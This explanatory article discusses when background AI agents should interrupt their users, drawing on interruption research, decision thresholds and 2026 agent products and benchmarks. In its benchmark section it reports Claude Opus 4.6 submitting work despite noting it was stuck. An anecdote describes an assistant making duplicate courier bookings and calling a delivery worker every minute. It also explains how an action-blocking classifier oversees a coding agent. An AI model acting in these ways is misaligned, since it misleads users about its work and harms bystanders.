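# When background AI agents should interrupt their users, and how to design the notifications

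## Background agents and the three ways they can handle a decision

A background agent is an AI system that carries out a delegated task over many steps while its user does something else. People use the word "agent" loosely. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages.

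In almost any long task, the agent faces a decision that its instructions don't settle. Asking the user interrupts her other work, but if the agent guesses instead, it may guess wrong and build on the mistake. The system's designer has to decide when the agent asks, how long a question may wait, and how the user learns what happened while she was away.

Interruption is hardly a problem with a chatbot, which waits for a prompt, as Google puts it in describing its own background tasks, and then replies within seconds to someone who is looking at the screen. Answering a chatbot's question takes that person little time, and a wrong guess gives her one useless reply. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work can stay with a project for hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, so a misunderstanding from the first ten minutes may affect all the later work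 before anyone looks. The agent may also have acted on that misunderstanding outside the chat. HotNews, a Romanian news site, points out that a user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, whereas a mistaken booking, email or purchase has consequences.

### One decision, handled three ways

For example, a finance manager has to write a report for her board by the evening. In the morning she gives an agent 240 supplier invoices and the quarter's bank statement, and asks it to match each invoice to a payment and prepare payments for whatever her company still owes. After forty minutes, with 190 invoices to go, the agent reaches two from the same printer, dated five days apart, with the same description and each for £1,840. The bank statement shows only one payment of £1,840. Either the printer billed one job twice, or the company ordered two jobs and has paid for one. The agent's best guess is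 a duplicate bill.

The agent can *ask and wait*, sending the manager the question immediately and stopping until she answers. If she notices the message after 25 minutes and takes one minute to reply, the agent has sat idle for those 25 minutes while 190 invoices unrelated to the printer were waiting. The manager has lost the minute plus the time she needs to get back into her paragraph.

The agent can *queue and continue*, which means it records the question for later and meanwhile does work that does not depend on the answer or that it can redo. In this example, the agent sets aside the printer's two invoices, matches the rest, and marks the total owed as provisional until the manager answers at lunch. This is practical because few of the entries depend on the answer. If the question were which of two sets of account codes the firm uses, every entry would depend on the answer, and the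 agent could safely do almost nothing while it waited.

Or the agent can *proceed and report*, which means it decides for itself, acts, and tells the manager afterwards. It marks the second invoice as a duplicate, carries on, and mentions the duplicate in its closing summary.

| | The guess was right (a duplicate) | The guess was wrong (two jobs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | A break in the manager's writing and 25 idle minutes, to confirm what the agent had guessed | The same break and the same idle time, but the books are correct |
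| Queue and continue | A minute at lunch; the total stays provisional until then | The same minute, plus redoing anything that rested on the guess |
| Proceed and report | One line to read | The printer goes unpaid until the manager spots the line or the printer complains; then someone has to repair the records |

The burden of asking and waiting is the same whether or not the agent's guess was right. If the agent proceeds and reports, the outcome depends almost entirely on the guess. The harm from a wrong guess depends on whether the manager reads that line in the summary and whether she can still undo what the agent did. She can fix a wrong label in a spreadsheet in seconds, but if the agent has also written to the printer to dispute the bill, correcting the spreadsheet won't retract the letter.

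Mistakes like this can create more work than the agent was supposed to save. The Indian newspaper Mint reported that a consultant in Bengaluru asked an AI personal assistant on WhatsApp to book a courier. He ended up with bookings on three platforms, a delayed refund, and a delivery worker who begged him to stop the AI, which was calling every minute.

That is only one anecdote, but Vaughan (2026), a blog summary of an experiment on coding tasks with incomplete instructions, gives a rough idea of how much of the lost performance asking can recover. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, solved 54.8% of the tasks when it could not ask questions. A system of several cooperating agents that could ask solved 69.4%, close to the 70.4% that the model solved with full instructions. Some of that gain may come from having several agents rather than from the questions, because a single agent that could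 ask solved only 61.2%. The single agent's score also suggests that an agent that is allowed to ask does not always ask the right questions.

### Clarifications, approvals and reports

A clarification, an approval and a report would look like the same sort of notification on the manager's phone, but the agent needs something different in each case. In a clarification, such as "Are these two invoices for the same job?", the agent asks for information it lacks. In an approval, such as "May I pay the printer £1,840 today?", the agent knows what it would do next but needs permission to do it. In a report, such as "I marked the second invoice as a duplicate", the agent says what it has done and needs no reply.

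The kind of message limits how the agent can handle the decision. When information is missing, the agent can use any of the three ways, since it can always guess. When it needs an approval, it cannot proceed and report, because making a payment before it is approved, for example, ignores the requirement. It can still queue the approval and work on other things.

They also tolerate delay differently. A clarification can wait as long as the agent has other work that doesn't depend on the answer. After that, the agent either stalls or does work it may have to redo. If the answer arrives after the task is finished, the agent can act on it only by redoing work.

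Delay to an approval holds up one action and often nothing else. The limit usually comes from outside the task: the printer's due date, say, or a discount that lapses on Friday. (Facts can also change between the manager's yes and the payment, which is a separate problem.)

A report can usually wait longest, but a report of something the agent has done also gives the user a chance to reverse it. If the bank releases the day's payments at five o'clock, a manager who gets a message about a doubtful payment at four can still stop it, but by six it is too late.

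### Practice in late 2026

Programmers were the first to work this way on a large scale. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes several coding agents running at once, each in its own worktree (a separate working copy of the code) so that they don't overwrite one another's work. At the most autonomous end of the scale, a coordinating program assigns agents tasks from a backlog, and the person steps in only when something fails. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a redesign of the desktop version of Claude Code, its coding agent, for running agents in parallel. At the company Nuro, research agents run overnight and return finished code changes for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

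The same announcement marks a change in how coding agents handle approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code used to ask and wait by default before it ran a command or modified a file. Users got these requests dozens or hundreds of times a day and came to approve them by habit. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans instead send each action through a classifier, a program that blocks whatever looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. Manual approvals return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak make much the same case for Cursor, another coding tool, arguing that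 an agent that asks too often creates a safety problem.

Companies released many personal agents for non-programmers in 2026 and describe them in similar terms. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents an agent that keeps working after the user closes the app. It contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before sending an email or buying something, and it keeps an audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that a separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or passes it to the user to decide.

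OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes team agents that run in the cloud and keep working when their users are not. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex have confirmation policies that can require approval before consequential actions. In September the company added Dots, personal agents that each have a computer in the cloud. In an example from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*, which is close to the finance manager's case, a Dot notices that the user has forgotten to send an invoice, prepares it, and asks the user to approve it. For reports, OpenAI plans an activity view that lists what a Dot is working on, what it is watching and what it has finished, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

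Since July, Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has been able to keep working while the user's laptop is closed (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). When it reaches a decision that only a person can make, it asks the user on their smartphone (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Cowork AI agent is now available on mobile and web*).

Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* likewise promises an agent that works while the phone is locked. Google's help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, explains that when Spark is using a remote browser and a website requires a sign-in, the task stops until the user takes over. This is a pure example of ask and wait, and the user may well have locked her phone and gone to bed before the task stops.

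Such pages describe intentions, and they are much clearer about approvals than about anything else. Sending an email or making a purchase requires the user's approval. Meta does not say whether Muse continues with the rest of a task while it waits for that approval, which is the difference between asking and waiting, on the one hand, and queueing the question and continuing, on the other. The pages also don't show how often agents actually return to their users, or why.

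### What Anthropic measured in Claude Code

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The study calls this period a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The findings below therefore mostly describe people who could have watched the agent work, with background work making up only a small share of turns.

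Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among those with around 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's interpretation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt later, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect users taking time to change the setting, and that experienced users may bring harder tasks that need more correction.

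If Anthropic's reading is right, it is only partly good news for background agents, because users have to notice a problem before they can step in. The finance manager can turn on automatic approval as easily as any programmer, but she is busy writing her board report, so she will not catch a mistake while the agent is making it.

That puts more weight on the agent's own stops. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it on complex tasks, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also sorted the reasons on each side:

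| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other details for a diagnosis | 21% | Claude took too long, got stuck or did too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
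| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

If the top three reasons on the left all count as clarifications, they make up 69% of the stops, against 11% for approvals. The product pages, with their examples of emails and purchases, suggest the reverse. The 11% probably leaves out most of the routine permission prompts, because those came from the product's settings rather than the model's own decision to stop. On the users' side, the 32% matters most here. In many of those cases the agent had presumably carried on without something it needed to know, and a person who was watching supplied it, whereas a background agent would have had to ask.

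This evidence doesn't show that Claude Code asked at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may have affected the counts. Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking it against the underlying sessions. The data cover a few months of one company's product, before the product stopped asking by default, so the 20% and 40% figures are a poor guide to what users do now.

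They also come overwhelmingly from software, where a user can test the result and usually reverse it. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other firms had built on Claude, about half of them in software engineering, Anthropic judged only 0.8% irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which an agent that handles invoices might send several times a day.

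## What an interruption costs the person

The finance manager needs about a minute to answer the agent's question about the printer's two invoices. The interruption cost is the time, errors and strain the question adds to her work on the board report, not counting that minute. Estimates of such costs range from about seven seconds to about 23 minutes, mostly because researchers measured different things, so it helps to follow one interruption from beginning to end.

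### The stages of an interruption

A phone alert can disrupt the manager's work on a sentence about profit margins even if she doesn't pick up the phone. In *The Attentional Cost of Receiving a Cell Phone Notification*, Stothart, Mitchum and Yehnert (2015) sent calls or texts to people doing a task that needed constant attention. The notifications made people perform worse even when they didn't touch their phones, and the effect was about as large as that of actively using a phone. A notification probably prompts thoughts unrelated to the task, such as who is writing.

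That result concerns performance on a laboratory task and can't be converted into minutes. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) summarises a study in which a notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds. Any sudden sound may produce some of this effect. *Cell Phones Notifications Are Less Distracting Than a Buzzer* (Johnson, Mahoney and Halvorson, 2020), a conference poster, reported fewer distractions from a familiar phone sound than from a buzzer. Either way, a report that needs no reply still distracts the user a little if it makes her phone buzz.

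If she responds, she switches to the interrupting task, works on it, and then returns to what she was doing. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, followed these stages in ordinary office work. For two weeks, they used software on the computers of 27 people at Microsoft to log what each person did after an email or instant-message alert.

| | Instant message | Email |
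|---|---|---|
| Alerts that people responded to within 15 seconds | 71% | 41% |
| Average delay for the other alerts | 8 min 48 s | 7 min 32 s |
| Average time away before returning to any program they had left | 8 min | 9 min 33 s |
| Average further time before they settled back into the interrupted work | 11 to 12 min | about 16 min |

People who put off an email alert finished paragraphs at one and a half times their usual rate before they switched, apparently to leave the work in a tidy state. Researchers use the term "breakpoint" for a moment between two units of activity, when there is little to hold in mind. After switching, people rarely dealt with just the one message. They opened emails at about seven times their normal rate and looked at other programs too.

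The last row of the table covers more than *resumption lag*, which is the time between the end of an interruption and the first action back on the interrupted task. Iqbal and Horvitz started timing when a person showed signs of returning to the work, for instance by closing the email program, and counted it as resumed only once the person had spent more than 15 seconds on it. People often visited several other windows in between. After 27% of alerts, they took more than two hours to get back to the window they had been using.

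The study had no comparison group, so these numbers don't show how much the alerts changed people's behavior. Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that an alert had caused any switch within 15 seconds of it. That is reasonable for the switch itself, but much less so for everything the person did afterward. Everyone they interviewed said that they habitually opened their email whether or not an alert had arrived, so some of the wandering in the table would have happened anyway, perhaps ten minutes later.

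### Why people lose their place

When the manager returns to her report, she has to remember what she was about to do. *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) defines a goal as a mental representation of an intention, such as "compare this margin with last year's". Altmann and Trafton argue that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and interfere with one another. Earlier theories often treated suspended goals as a stack of plates, with the old goal waiting intact underneath the new one.

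In Altmann and Trafton's model, every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal determines what the person does next. They call the expected activation of the right goal's strongest rival the interference level. If the right goal's expected activation is above that level, the person is more likely to retrieve it than any other goal. Activation also fluctuates at random, so she will still sometimes retrieve the wrong goal, but the risk shrinks as the gap between the two levels grows.

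An interruption narrows that gap. *A* falls with the time since she last used the goal, quickly at first and then more slowly. *I* may also rise, because answering the agent requires new goals such as "find the printer's purchase order". She has to strengthen each new goal until it stands out from the old ones, which takes time. The stronger she makes it, the more it competes with the report afterwards.

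According to the model, a cue brings the old goal back only if it is present both when she suspends the goal, so that she associates the two, and when she returns. If she left last year's margin open beside the half-written sentence, seeing both again will probably remind her of the comparison. If answering the agent covered them with four new windows, she has to reconstruct it. *No Task Left Behind* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), an observational study of 24 workers at a financial services company, gives the example of a blinking cursor after the last typed word. One worker said he would forget what he had been testing and sometimes test it again.

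Altmann and Trafton checked the model against data from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and must keep several unfinished steps in mind. Later experiments tested its predictions about interruptions more directly:

- Trafton and colleagues (2003) gave some people eight seconds' warning before an interruption. Those people prepared more and resumed faster than people who got no warning, although the unwarned group improved with practice.
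- Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving a similar puzzle. The participants took longer to retrieve their goal if they had been away longer, and also if the interrupting task was more complex.

So a four-minute question should take more of the manager's time than a one-minute question, even after subtracting the time she spends answering. The office data also fit the part about cues. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people took longer to return to mostly hidden windows than to mostly visible ones. This is only a correlation, since people may also be quicker to cover up work they care less about.

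### Attention left on the previous task

Interruptions can also worsen the answer that the agent gets. In *Why is it so hard to do my work*, Leroy (2009) studied what she calls attention residue, the part of a person's attention that stays on one task after they move to another. Participants worked on a word task and then assessed CVs. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, people who had finished the word task under time pressure did better on the CVs than people who hadn't finished it or had finished it without pressure. Leroy attributes this to the sense of closure people get from finishing under time pressure, which frees them to concentrate on the next task.

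An interrupted task is almost by definition unfinished. If the agent asks about the invoices while the manager is in the middle of a paragraph, part of her attention may still be on the paragraph when she decides whether the printer billed her twice. If she has to phone the printer before she can settle the question, part of her attention may stay on the invoices when she returns to the report.

Leroy later tested a remedy, described in the University of Washington's *Task interrupted* (2018), in which people write a brief plan for returning to a task before they switch to another. In two laboratory studies, with 66 and 44 students, those who wrote the plan remembered more of the résumés they read next and made better decisions about them. Leroy did not test whether the plan helped people when they returned to the first task, but expects that it would.

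### Faster work and more strain

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) found that people spent less time on their work itself when they were interrupted often. In the experiment, 48 people, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager and answered three sets of 12 emails. They worked through one set without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes, either with questions about human resources or with unrelated ones, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. The times below exclude the interruptions, and the ratings are on a 20-point scale.

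| | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to answer the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors in the emails | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The interrupted participants finished about 10% sooner, with no significant difference in errors or politeness. They wrote a little less, and they rated their stress about a third higher. Mark and her colleagues think that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. They add that, because the experiment didn't measure speed immediately after each question, each interruption may still have caused a short delay that the faster pace hid.

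This experiment doesn't justify letting a background agent interrupt freely. The emails were short and routine, and a fact sheet supplied the answers, so participants had much less to hold in mind between emails than someone writing a board report would. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and a half, which is too short to show whether people get used to the strain or whether it builds up over a week.

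### Where the 23 minutes came from

The most quoted figure for recovering from an interruption is 23 minutes and 15 seconds. It comes from Gloria Mark, who gave it in a Gallup interview, *Too Many Interruptions at Work*, and explained the method in slides for a talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008). The figure does not appear in the 2008 experiment.

Researchers followed 36 office workers for about three days each and timed their activities to the second. They grouped the activities into "working spheres", which are roughly projects. When a worker broke off from a project, the researchers measured how long she took to return to it. They measured this only for work resumed on the same day, and left out interruptions in the last hour. Workers resumed 81.9% of interrupted work that day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. In between, they worked on an average of 1.92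 other projects.

The figure therefore measures how long someone is away from a task. Suppose the finance manager stops writing at 11:00 to answer the agent, joins a planned call at 11:02, and returns to her report at 11:23. The researchers would have recorded 23 minutes, though she may have needed only a few seconds to find her place. They did not measure how well people concentrated after returning, or how much of the time away they wasted. Mark told Gallup that 23 minutes "I guess is not so long", and she was more worried about the other projects people worked on in between.

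The average also doesn't show how much the gaps varied. In 2005, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris reported a similar average for their 24 workers, 25 minutes and 26 seconds, with a standard deviation of nearly 55 minutes. A standard deviation twice the mean implies many short gaps and a few very long ones. If the gaps followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for durations, the median would be about 11 minutes.

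The popular versions dropped most of this. A New York Times Magazine passage that Poynter reproduces still described 25 minutes "to return to that task", which is roughly what the researchers had measured. Schelenz, writing for the University of California, says "recovering from an interruption" can take almost half an hour. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus* summarises a Forbes article as saying that people need over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus", which the study didn't measure. NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) also objects to the word "fully", because if someone gets back 95% of her focus in the first minute, it hardly matters how long the rest takes.

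### Seconds or minutes?

People also interrupt themselves often, which is another reason to be careful about assuming that every notification takes whole minutes from the user's work. In Mark's slides, 44% of interruptions were internal, meaning that workers broke off by their own choice, for instance to check something on the computer. Silencing the agent completely therefore won't give the manager an uninterrupted morning.

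Some interruptions also help. Workers in the 2005 study disliked switching projects but welcomed questions about the project they were working on, which one manager called "interactions" rather than disruptions. The 2008 experiment only partly supports that view, because questions on the same topic saved no time and caused about as much stress as unrelated ones. Still, a question can help in ways the experiment didn't measure. For example, if the printer's second invoice would change a total in the board report, the manager writing it will want to know before she finishes the page.

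The disruption that Dolan describes in the laboratory lasted seconds, whereas the times in Iqbal and Horvitz's office study ran to many minutes. Both can be right because they measure different things. A laboratory participant has one task to return to, usually still on the screen, so the experiment isolates the time she needs to find her place. An office worker also has an inbox, colleagues and other deadlines, and the field studies count the time she spends on those too.

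The main uncertainty for a designer is how much of the wandering the agent causes, which nobody has measured well for background agents. Agents may also add a burden of their own. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a user who leaves an agent running still has to keep track of it while doing something else.

### Estimating the cost for one user

Even a rough estimate is better than applying 23 minutes to everyone. The estimate should be for one person doing one activity, because people differ and a board report is more fragile than an inbox. The cost *C* of one request that she answers, in minutes, is

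*C* = *s* + *L* + *pD* + *qR*

where

- *s* is the time she takes to notice the request and get to it
- *L* is the resumption lag
- *p* is the chance that she drifts into something else before returning, and *D* is how many minutes she loses if she does
- *q* is the chance that the interruption causes a mistake in her own work, and *R* is how many minutes she needs to repair it.

*D* should include only time that she would count as lost and would not have lost anyway. A planned call doesn't belong in it.

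In the low case, the manager might finish a paragraph of her board report, then answer in a small window beside the draft. In the middle case, she might stop mid-paragraph to answer on her laptop. In the high case, she might be working out a figure in her head when she picks up her phone to answer and sees eleven unread emails.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s*, noticing and switching | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
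| *L*, resumption lag | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| *p* × *D*, drifting | 0 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |
| *q* × *R*, mistakes | 0 | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| **Total in minutes** | **0.3** | **3** | **13** |

The 8 and the 15 are based on Iqbal and Horvitz, who found that people spent eight minutes away from their task after an instant message and 11 to 16 minutes settling back in. Both numbers are probably too high as measures of lost time, for the reasons above. The other entries are starting guesses. A notification that she notices but doesn't open takes about 0.1 minutes of her time, going by the seven-second result, so twenty take about two minutes.

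The designer can then replace the guesses with records:

1. For a week, log when the manager closes each request from the agent and when she next types in the document she had left. The difference is *L*, plus any drifting.
2. At the end of each day, ask her which of the longer gaps were wasted, and whether she found any mistakes that she blames on an interruption.
3. Pick some random moments when the agent sent nothing, and log how much she wandered after those. Subtract that from the drifting.
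4. With about twenty records, take the third-shortest cost as the low case, the median as the middle and the third-longest as the high. An average of so few would depend too much on one long gap.

Drifting makes up more than half of the total in both the middle and high cases, so *p* and *D* are the numbers to measure first. The designer can also partly control them, since a manager who can answer beside her draft doesn't have to see her inbox.

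The designer should record stress separately from time. She can ask the manager to rate her stress from 1 to 20 at the end of the morning, on days with many requests and on days with few. In the email experiment, interrupted participants finished each set about two minutes sooner, but their stress went up by a third, which an estimate in minutes alone would have missed.

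## Choosing whether to ask, queue or proceed

A designer who has a rough estimate of what an interruption costs the finance manager can compare asking, queuing and proceeding. The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost over many similar decisions.

### Horvitz's thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and could show her calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated from the words of the message how likely she was to want this, then did nothing, asked her, or went ahead.

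Horvitz starts with just two options, acting and doing nothing. The user either wants the service or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes, and he gives each a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for her. If *g* is the probability that she wants the service, the expected utility of acting is

*g* × (utility of acting if she wants it) + (1 − *g*) × (utility of acting if she doesn't)

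Doing nothing has a matching formula. The two are equal when

*g* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

where *H* is the harm of acting when she doesn't want it, compared with leaving her alone, and *B* is the benefit of acting when she does. If an unwanted calendar does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, LookOut should open the calendar only when *g* is above 75%.

Usually, a needless question annoys the user less than a needless action, but if she did want the calendar, she would rather get it without being asked. Horvitz therefore uses two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

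Both thresholds depend on the circumstances. When the user is deep in another task, an unwanted action does more harm, so LookOut should need more evidence before it acts. When she is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so it should act on less evidence. Horvitz adds that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, so a program doesn't have to calculate utilities. LookOut let its users do this.

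Doing nothing is rarely useful for a background agent, since the manager has already asked for the work. But the agent can queue the question, which LookOut could not do.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much the agent expects an answer to improve its decision. Suppose a wrong guess would waste an hour of the manager's time and the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong. Guessing then wastes 12 minutes on average. A reliable answer prevents that loss, so it is worth 12 minutes, and asking is better than guessing if it takes less of the manager's time than that.

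Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a procedure for language models:

1. The agent lists what the user might want, with a probability for each possibility, and finds the best action on that basis.
2. For each question it could ask, it imagines the possible answers, revises the probabilities after each one, and finds the best action again.
3. It averages the results over the answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question to the user.
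4. It asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

In tests that included medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this approach did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to keep asking until the model's confidence passed a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold ignores the stakes, even though 80% confidence is plenty for labeling a spreadsheet and far too little for making a payment.

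It also ignores whether the answer would change anything. The agent may not know whether the printer produced leaflets or posters, but if both belong in the same account, it doesn't need to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ambiguous questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods that asked in order to reduce uncertainty needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-based method, for about the same accuracy. The value-based method also asked less when the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because acting and being corrected was often just as informative. However, language models played the users in these tests, and they may be more patient about correcting mistakes than a manager facing a deadline.

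### Three zones for the printer's invoices

In the printer example, the agent guesses that the second invoice is a duplicate. Below, *p* is the chance that this guess is wrong, and losses are measured in minutes of the manager's time. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Cost in every case | Extra cost if the guess is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | 3 for the interruption, 1 to answer, 5 for the delay | None | 9 |
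| Queue and continue | 1 to answer at lunch, 1 to recall what the question is about | 15 to redo work | 2 + 15*p* |
| Proceed and report | 0.5 to read a line in the summary | 60 to find the mistake and repair the records | 0.5 + 60*p* |

The 3 is the middle estimate from the previous section. The 5 comes from assuming that the agent sits idle for 25 minutes and that the manager would give up a fifth of a minute of her own time to avoid each idle minute.

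Proceeding is cheaper than queueing when

0.5 + 60*p* < 2 + 15*p*, so 45*p* < 1.5, so *p* < 3.3%

Queueing is cheaper than asking at once when

2 + 15*p* < 9, so 15*p* < 7, so *p* < 46.7%

The agent should therefore proceed if *p* is below about 3%, queue the question if *p* is between 3% and 47%, and ask at once above that. If it puts the chance of a mistake at 20%, the expected time lost is 9 minutes for asking, 5 for queueing and 12.5 for proceeding, so it should queue the question.

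If the agent could only ask or proceed, the two options would break even at about 14%. When it can also queue the question, queuing is the best choice over a large range on both sides of that point, including for almost every question with two possible answers. An agent that picks the likelier of two answers is wrong at most half the time, so it would ask at once only when the two were almost equally likely. Values of *p* above 50% require at least three plausible answers.

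The zones depend on the costs as much as on *p*:

| Situation | Change in expected cost | Proceed | Queue | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The printer's invoices | None | Below 3% | 3% to 47% | Above 47% |
| The manager is working out a figure in her head | Asking: 19 | Below 3% | Above 3% | Never |
| A label that she can correct in a minute | Proceeding: 0.5 + *p* | Always | Never | Never |
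| Account codes that every entry depends on | Queueing: 2 + 100*p*; proceeding: 0.5 + 120*p* | Below 7% | Never | Above 7% |

Queueing is never the cheapest option for the account codes, because the agent has no independent work to do while the question waits.

### Looking for the answer first

Before it asks or guesses, the agent can look for the answer itself, perhaps in the company's purchase orders. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this choice. If *r* is the chance that the records contain the answer and *f* is the chance that one search finds it if it is there, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

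*rf*(1 − *f*)^*k* / (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *f*)^*k*)

With *r* at 50% and *f* at 60%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8% chance. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

Wang and colleagues also show that when to ask depends on more than uncertainty. An agent with plenty of work that doesn't depend on the answer may do better to ask early, since the user can reply while the agent continues. The agent should therefore queue the printer question as soon as it finds the two invoices, even if the manager won't look until lunch. If it finds the purchase order in the meantime, it can withdraw the question.

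### An action that the agent cannot undo

Suppose the agent concludes that the company did order two jobs and owes the printer £1,840. The bank can't recall a payment once it is sent, so the designer lets the agent fill in the payee, amount and reference but not send the payment.

This removes proceeding and reporting from the comparison. The agent can ask for approval at once, at a cost of 9, or queue the prepared payment, at a cost of 2 + 15*p*, where *p* is now the chance that something in the payment is wrong. The proceed zone disappears, and the queue zone runs from zero to 47%. Even an agent that is certain has to wait for the manager's approval, but if the payment is right, she can give it in a couple of minutes at lunch. If the payment is due before lunch, the designer should add the late fee to the cost of queueing, which may make it worth interrupting her.

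### Do agents know when they need to ask?

The agent has to estimate *p* itself, and this is the least reliable number in the calculation. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But when given only the question, they nearly always answered it. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

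A designer should therefore make the agent estimate *p* as a separate step rather than rely on it to flag uncertainty unprompted. The estimate may still be wrong, since many of the models also labeled clear questions as ambiguous.

Agents have a harder problem, because they may discover that something is missing only halfway through the work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took database and coding tasks and removed or confused three to five necessary facts in each. The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a fact only if the question was about one of these gaps. An agent had to close every gap to solve a task, and had three attempts. These are the results for the database tasks:

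| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to decide whether to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the coding tasks, no model solved more than 10% when it had to decide whether to ask. Trinh and colleagues think that the models know so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a standard solution and don't notice that anything is missing. But in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

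Newer models do much better. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with about 28%. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at about 80% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. If the scores still count solved tasks, the best agent now finds and closes all the gaps in roughly four out of five tasks. Some of the improvement may come from training on similar tasks, since 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks are public. But that could be a real improvement too, because when Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model on the database tasks, it also got better at asking during coding tasks.

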